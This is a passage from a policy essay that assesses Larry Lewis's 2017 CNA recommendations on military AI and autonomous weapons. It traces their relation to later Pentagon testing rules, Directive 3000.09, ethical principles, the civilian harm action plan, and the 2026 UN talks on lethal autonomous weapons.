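Clark's objection also shows a conflict within Lewis's advice. A commercial product that the Pentagon buys in a hurry is unlikely to meet military standards, and a fast follower doesn't have time to make it comply. Translation software would ease that conflict. It wouldn't solve the problem in Wallin's example, where two drones can read each other's messages but reach different conclusions about the target. Systems may therefore be able to use different data formats, but rules about when to hold fire need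 to be agreed beforehand.

Eight years after Lewis's report, Wallin's CNAS study makes similar recommendations, including coordinated testing, shared simulations alongside live trials, and leaders in each service responsible for interoperability. The Department of Defense's *Pathway to AI Readiness* still asks organisations to consider whether they can share data and systems across different platforms. The department has a formal policy on certifying the interoperability of information technology, but Wallin argues that existing technical standards deal mainly with how machines communicate and much less with how they should behave around one another.

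### Freedom of action

Lewis uses "freedom of action" to mean the United States' continued ability to use autonomy and AI in its operations. A treaty or an act of Congress could take that ability away. An ally might refuse to fight alongside autonomous weapons, or a commander might not trust them enough to use them. Lewis's measures are meant to address the concerns behind all these constraints, and they begin with an examination of the overall risks of lethal autonomy.

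Operators and commanders would get extensive training to familiarise them with the systems. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supports this. CSET's analysts thought that in the short term AI would endanger national security more by failing to perform as promised, or through misuse by inexperienced troops, than by replacing people. Good training would therefore have to teach people when to distrust a system. Training meant only to make them comfortable with autonomy could encourage the overconfidence that Patriot crews had shown.

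Lewis also called for a new approach to testing and evaluation. In two studies, Ilachinski found that existing test practices did not account for an enemy who adapts or for "unanticipated emergent behavior", which Directive 3000.09 requires tests to examine. This is behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when a complex system interacts with its surroundings.

Testing is difficult partly because there are too many combinations of conditions to try. Suppose a weapon's behaviour depends on just 30 conditions, each either present or absent. That makes more than a billion combinations, and testing them all at one per second would take 34 years. Real environments are far more varied. Engineers can test a sample, but then they need some reason to believe the weapon will behave similarly in the cases they skipped.

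With a learning system, that reason is hard to find. Ilachinski used the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its programmers did not know what rules it followed to choose its moves, and one move surprised Lee so much that he left the room for 15 minutes. If a weapon acted as unexpectedly, the result could be the kind of unintended attack that testers are trying to rule out.

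A system that keeps learning can also change so much that its earlier test results no longer apply. Ilachinski concluded that it would need periodic retesting and recertification, at intervals that depended on its history and experience. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes a similar rule in US policy, under which a weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. Applied strictly, this rule would make it almost impossible to keep a weapon certified if it learned during every mission. The military could stop the weapon from learning in the field and release tested updates instead, but it would then adapt more slowly. Sadler preferred continuous testing, with improvements spreading quickly to every machine, but errors could spread the same way.

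Lewis wanted the United States to develop an export policy for autonomy and to deal with points of friction in coalitions, but these aims can conflict. The month before Lewis's report, AIN's aviation news report *Under Trump Administration, US Reviews Drone Export Policy* (2017) said that officials were considering looser rules on drone sales. They later made it easier to export drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour by reinterpreting an international agreement on missile technology. Close allies had explicitly asked them not to, according to Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*. Exports can help allies use the same equipment, but a government that ignores its allies' objections to drone exports will find it harder to reassure them about autonomous weapons. CNAS (2025) warned that coalitions also face a growing technical problem as each country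 builds its own military AI.

CNA also recommends "substantive engagement" with Congress, international forums and civil society groups. Such engagement could clear up widespread confusion. Even Ilachinski shared the common misconception that Directive 3000.09 bans lethal autonomous weapons. In the 2018 recommendations, Lewis wrote that some common fears about military AI did not match the technology or how armed forces use it, and he proposed to address them through dialogue.

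People can understand the technology and still oppose it. A sincere study of the risks has to leave open the possibility that some weapons are too dangerous to use, and dialogue is substantive only if critics can change the policy. Lewis's goal of preserving freedom of action makes both harder, because it rests on the assumption that the United States should keep the option of using autonomous weapons. Better testing and training would make these weapons safer whether or not one accepts that assumption, but the diplomatic measures depend on it much more.

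### The case for a ban

In July 2015, more than 1,000 robotics and AI researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. Ilachinski reports that by December 2016 the letter had over 20,000 signatures, and the states meeting at the CCW had voted to convene a group of government experts on the subject. He noted that the group's work could eventually lead to a ban.

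Part of the case for a ban concerns the law of war. Soldiers have to recognise when an enemy is surrendering and judge whether an attack's likely harm to civilians is excessive for what it would achieve. It is unclear how engineers would write such judgements into software. Ilachinski didn't call for a ban, but the report's findings on testing strengthen this argument. If testers can't establish how a learning weapon will behave in a new situation, nobody can promise that it will spare civilians there.

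Opponents also ask who would be responsible for an unlawful killing. The NSCAI answered that a person can remain accountable without overseeing every step, because once someone has authorised an attack on "a target or group of targets", a machine can do the rest. This is convincing when the person has approved a particular ship or radar, but much less so when the "group" is every armed fighter in a district and the machine decides who belongs to it. The commander could still be held to account, but for choices they did not make and could not have predicted.

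Autonomous weapons might also make war more likely, even if they never hit the wrong person. Sadler, who favoured learning machines, acknowledged that governments might go to war more readily if fewer of their own soldiers would die. Hasik cited Benjamin Jensen of the Marine Corps University, who worried that faster decisions in battle could make a successful first strike more feasible and so make a crisis less stable. Lewis's safeguards against mistaken attacks address neither danger, and accurate weapons might make both worse.

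CNA points out, as an argument against a ban, that other states are moving rapidly towards autonomous systems. Ilachinski noted that terrorist groups could already fit shop-bought drones with free image-recognition software, and no treaty would stop them. Sadler added that machines do not kill for revenge. The point about terrorists is weaker than it looks, since a treaty that restrained only large armies would still prevent those armies from building such weapons by the thousand. But a ban that only the United States and its allies obeyed would leave them at a disadvantage and do little for civilians elsewhere, so the point about rival states is stronger.

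CNA's later paper *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting* recommends a "crawl-walk-run" approach, much like Lewis's idea of starting with easier tasks such as missile defence. Some supporters of a ban might accept the first steps, since the 2015 letter was about offensive weapons, but they would object to the later ones. Under CNA's approach, good results in one setting are a reason to try another, whereas a ban would rule out some uses however well earlier trials had gone.

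## How the report was received and what later US policy did

Several later US policies resemble Lewis's recommendations, but that doesn't show that officials got the ideas from Lewis. Many people in Washington were worried about slow purchasing and mistaken attacks in 2017, and some of the official wording that sounds like Lewis's is older than the report. Better evidence would be an official document that cites the report, a record of Lewis advising the people who wrote a policy, or a distinctive phrase of Lewis's that they repeated. There is almost no evidence of this kind that the report changed policy. There is better evidence that Lewis's studies of civilian casualties, which began years earlier, did.

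### Citations of the report

The only citations of the report that are easy to find are Lewis's own. *Redefining Human Control* cites it, and *AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018) cites it in a footnote as background on the Third Offset, not for its recommendations. Pentagon, congressional and UN documents may also cite it, but such citations would probably be easier to find if the report had become a standard work on military AI.

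The small number of citations is only weak evidence that officials ignored the report. Pentagon directives mostly cite laws and other directives, and an official who got an idea from one of Lewis's talks would have had no reason to cite anything.

### Lewis's work in 2018

Lewis presented the argument of *Redefining Human Control* at the CCW talks in April 2018. According to CNA, Lewis wanted the UN to develop "a comprehensive safety net woven from existing best practices" instead of focusing on the final decision to fire. In a second statement in August, Lewis complained that states were "still talking past one another" because they had not defined the problem well enough.

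The next year, the CCW's member states endorsed a list of guiding principles. One allows for people to interact with a weapon at "various stages of the life cycle". This is close to the position Lewis had presented to the delegates in person. But Ekelhof and the Red Cross had made similar arguments, so Lewis deserves at most part of the credit.

In *AI and Autonomy in War*, published the same August, Lewis described how BP's chief executive promised to put safety first and made employees put lids on their coffee cups while walking. Three years later, the company's Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded. Lewis thought people debating military AI were making the same kind of mistake by dwelling on killer robots and the end of humanity, when civilian casualties and friendly fire were more likely to result from ordinary failures in operations, testing, training and policy.

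The paper also warns that AI could make targeting decisions harder to explain, a danger that CNA's summary of the 2017 recommendations does not mention. Lewis compares this to "signature strikes", in which US forces attacked people because of how they behaved, without knowing who they were. This is a serious problem for Lewis's own safeguards, because nobody can properly monitor a weapon's misidentifications without finding out afterwards why it chose a target.

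Lewis's dismissal of the larger fears has held up less well. It relied partly on "the current state of the technology" and on treating general AI as a separate subject with a different timeline. General-purpose systems have become far more capable since 2018, and armed forces now use them, so the two subjects are harder to separate.

In October 2018, Lewis sent the federal government suggestions for its revised plan for AI research. He repeated, almost word for word, CNA's prediction that commercial research "will dwarf" the government's. He also named close allies as the one advantage the United States had over China and Russia, and asked how the country could benefit from those allies' research.

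The revised plan, published in June 2019, added partnerships between the government and outside organisations as a new priority. Lewis had put relations with industry and universities first on the list of topics. Companies and universities had their own reasons to want such partnerships, and the government had invited anyone to comment. Lewis had a documented opportunity to influence the plan, but there is no sign that the submission made the difference.

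### AI safety and the Pentagon's ethical principles

The Pentagon published a summary of its first AI strategy on 12 February 2019. It promised new approaches to testing AI, as Lewis had recommended, and said it would look for ways to use AI to "reduce unintentional harm and collateral damage". Lewis told the news site Axios the same day that the Pentagon was taking "a very strong stance saying there are virtuous uses of AI".

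Lewis had been making that case in public for nine months. In May and June 2018 Lewis published two articles on using AI to reduce the human cost of war, one of them a response to Google's troubles over Project Maven. The strategy is closer to those articles than to the 2017 report, whose advice on civilians was mainly about preventing autonomous weapons from attacking them. No known record shows that Lewis helped write the strategy.

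Lewis soon became less enthusiastic. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), a plan for the Navy, Lewis complained that safety could seem "the forgotten stepchild of ethics". The Pentagon had an advisory board working on ethical principles, and its new Joint AI Center was talking about hiring ethicists. The Pentagon had taken no comparable steps on safety, although its strategy gave safety and ethics equal prominence.

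Lewis used "safety" to mean preventing outcomes such as civilian casualties, fratricide and accidental escalation into a wider conflict. Ethicists can help decide whether a particular use of AI is acceptable, but it takes engineers and people who know naval operations to find out how often a system mistakes a fishing boat for a warship and what a crew should do about it.

The plan divides the risks into those of AI in general and those of particular military uses. The general risks are bias, unpredictable or unexplainable behaviour, and tampering. Lewis wanted the Navy to work on these with companies and universities, and some of that work would inform the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09. For the military risks, Lewis recommended regular experiments with careful assessment of the results, much as the 2017 report had recommended for interoperability. Lewis also wanted the Navy to make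 one person or office responsible for AI safety.

The office of the Chief of Naval Operations sponsored the plan, so Lewis had at least one official audience for these ideas. In December 2019, however, Lewis wrote in the online magazine War on the Rocks that the Pentagon had "done little to act on promises" about the safety risks of AI, and just as little to use AI to make war safer.

Two months later the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The last two are largely about safety. Reliable AI has well-defined uses, and the department tests it for those uses throughout its life. Governable AI can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can "disengage or deactivate" a system that behaves in ways they did not intend.

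The ethics process did produce commitments on safety, which weakens Lewis's complaint but doesn't refute it. A principle that AI must be reliable doesn't specify how many errors are too many or who has the authority to stop a programme that exceeds the limit. There is also no sign that Lewis contributed to the principles, which came from the advisory board that Lewis had criticised for covering only half of the problem.

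### The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09

The January 2023 directive addresses the same issues as Lewis's advice on lethal autonomous weapons. One of its stated purposes is to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", a phrase similar to Lewis's "inadvertent engagements". The 2012 directive already contained the phrase "unintended engagements", so the similarity does not show that Lewis influenced the 2023 directive, and Lewis may have borrowed from the 2012 one.

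Lewis had asked the Pentagon to develop criteria for senior reviews. The 2012 directive already contained some, and the revision made them more specific:

- A weapon must complete its attacks within the geographic area that its commander intended, as well as within the intended time.
- A weapon that uses AI must be consistent with the 2020 ethical principles.
- A new working group advises the senior officials, and a flow chart helps programme managers work out whether a weapon needs their approval.

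The 2023 directive also changed the reviewers. Under an earlier arrangement, described in a Congressional Research Service primer, the under secretary for research could stand in for the under secretary for acquisition. Under the directive, the research official takes part before development and the acquisition official before fielding, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs replaces the Chairman. The Pentagon had split its old acquisition office in two in 2018, which explains most of these changes without assuming any influence from Lewis.

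The revision moved policy somewhat closer to what Lewis had recommended, but no known record connects Lewis with it. It did little to address cases like the Patriot's. The exemption for human-supervised defensive weapons remains, and it now also covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles. The criteria remain general, and officials don't specifically have to ask whether a weapon checks its targets against other units' data.

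The definitions matter as much as the criteria, because they determine which weapons need a review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued in July for updating them and warned that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. If programme managers can't agree, one may send a weapon for review while another treats a similar weapon as semi-autonomous and skips the review. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has changed the directive since then.

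### Using AI to protect civilians

In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski argued that the debate about military AI had concentrated on the legal duty not to attack civilians and neglected the duty to take precautions to protect them. They proposed software that would do four things:

- watch the area around a target and raise an alert if more people arrive;
- compare recent images with those that planners used to estimate collateral damage, and point out changes such as an extra car beside a building;
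- notice when operators who are following a suspect's vehicle have started following a civilian's by mistake;
- recognise protective symbols such as the red cross.

Australia's armed forces had already tested symbol recognition in the field. All four tools could be useful whether a person or a machine decides to fire, so using them doesn't require accepting autonomous weapons. But an alert helps only if it reaches the right person, and the analysts' warning in Uruzgan did not.

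*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021; Lewis was one of the four authors) addresses that problem more directly. It cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, in which the vast majority came from human error and only some from a deliberate decision that an attack was worth the harm to civilians. In 2015 US forces attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan even though the charity had reported its location and the building was on the military's no-strike list. Even a clearly marked roof may not protect a building, because a pilot using an infrared sensor can't necessarily make out a coloured symbol.

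The paper proposes a shared network on which aid workers, armed forces and machines could report protected people and places. A blockchain, a record that many parties hold and none can secretly alter, would show who had sent what. The record could also make it harder for a commander to deny receiving a warning. But the paper acknowledges that some forces attack hospitals on purpose, and a reliable map of hospitals would help them too.

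Lewis and Ilachinski were not optimistic that armed forces would adopt such tools. They found that militaries were not seeking equipment for its value in protecting civilians. Even precision weapons, which can reduce collateral damage, were bought to destroy targets more effectively.

### The civilian harm action plan

Lewis's clearest link to later policy is through work that had little to do with AI. In the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress required an independent study of how the Pentagon handled civilian casualties. The Pentagon asked RAND to do the study, which RAND carried out with CNA, and Lewis was one of its six authors.

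For *U.S. Department of Defense Civilian Casualty Policies and Procedures* (2022), McNerney, Tarini and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people, including officials, military planners and staff of aid and human rights groups. They found that investigators usually treated each incident separately and that even the troops involved often never saw the results. Investigation reports also varied widely in detail. Sewall and Lewis had found the same fault in 2010, as had a Joint Staff review in 2018.

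One finding was that commands planning for a major war against an opponent such as China or Russia were "unprepared to address civilian-harm issues". The Pentagon wanted the Third Offset's new technology for that kind of war.

In August 2022 the Pentagon released its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. Some of these closely match Lewis's concerns. The plan calls for "red teams", independent groups that challenge a unit's assumptions, partly to prevent it from misidentifying targets. It also calls for a shared database of incidents, similar to what McNerney and colleagues had recommended. Both measures would help the military catch misidentifications and learn from them, though the plan covers US operations generally and is not specific to autonomous weapons.

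According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, Congress's auditors found that nine studies published between April 2013 and March 2022 were "fundamental" to the plan. RAND and the Joint Staff were among the publishers. The inspector general does not list the titles, but Lewis's 2013 study for the Joint Staff and the RAND study both fit that description. Lewis therefore probably influenced the plan through research that the government had commissioned. The Third Offset report can't have been one of the nine, because CNA published it and is not among the publishers.

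The plan made progress at first. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the objectives and partly completed the other four. The Army had reopened a school for red teams, the Joint Special Operations Command had created training on cognitive bias, and the database was on schedule to open that October. There had also been delays. About fourteen parts of the department had trouble hiring qualified people, and the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions.

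That February, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed closing or drastically shrinking the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which was created under the plan to give commands expert help. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan. In May, the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center.

As of April 2026 the Defense Secretary had not announced a decision, but much of the programme had already stopped. The Army stopped funding the database and red team instructors. The centre lost its leaders and many of its staff, and one combatant command had dropped most of its civilian harm work by March 2025. None of the 11 objectives was fully complete by the deadline.

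The inspector general warned in May 2026 that the department might no longer comply with a civilian casualty policy that federal law requires. Military officials told the inspectors that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and that the cuts increased the risk to US personnel and missions. The Pentagon's policy chief rejected a recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law. The Joint Staff disputed some of the findings, including that no objective was complete, but the inspectors said it had supplied no new evidence.

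This matters for autonomous weapons, though the plan was not about them, because Lewis's proposal to monitor weapons for misidentifications depends on people collecting reports, looking for patterns and passing on what they learn. The Pentagon had begun to build an organisation to do this work for attacks of every kind, and then took much of it apart.

### Speed and rules in 2026

The Pentagon has been much keener on Lewis's advice to adopt technology quickly. Its January 2026 AI strategy set a goal of deploying the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up their use of AI, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*.

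The Pentagon is also planning an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it in the autumn, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that followed two months later. The Pentagon aims for the command to start work by October 2027. A single command could make it easier to agree on how different drones should behave around one another, but it could also put more drones into service before anyone has agreed.

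None of this shows that officials were following Lewis. Commercial AI had improved so much by 2026 that the Pentagon had little need of a nine-year-old report to justify buying it. But Lewis had presented speed and protection against mistaken attacks as parts of one programme, and the Pentagon was pushing for more speed while cutting staff who worked on protection.

In Geneva, the United States has so far kept the freedom of action that Lewis wanted to preserve. On 21 November 2026 the states meeting at the CCW agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The UN Secretary-General had wanted negotiations to begin that year. Activists blamed Russia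 and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language.

The result in Geneva came more from procedure than from the engagement with critics that Lewis had recommended. The CCW decides by consensus, so one country can block a treaty even if most countries want it, as campaigners said they did. States that want binding rules could still negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did with landmines and cluster munitions. The United States would not have to join, but if some of its allies did, fighting alongside them could become harder.
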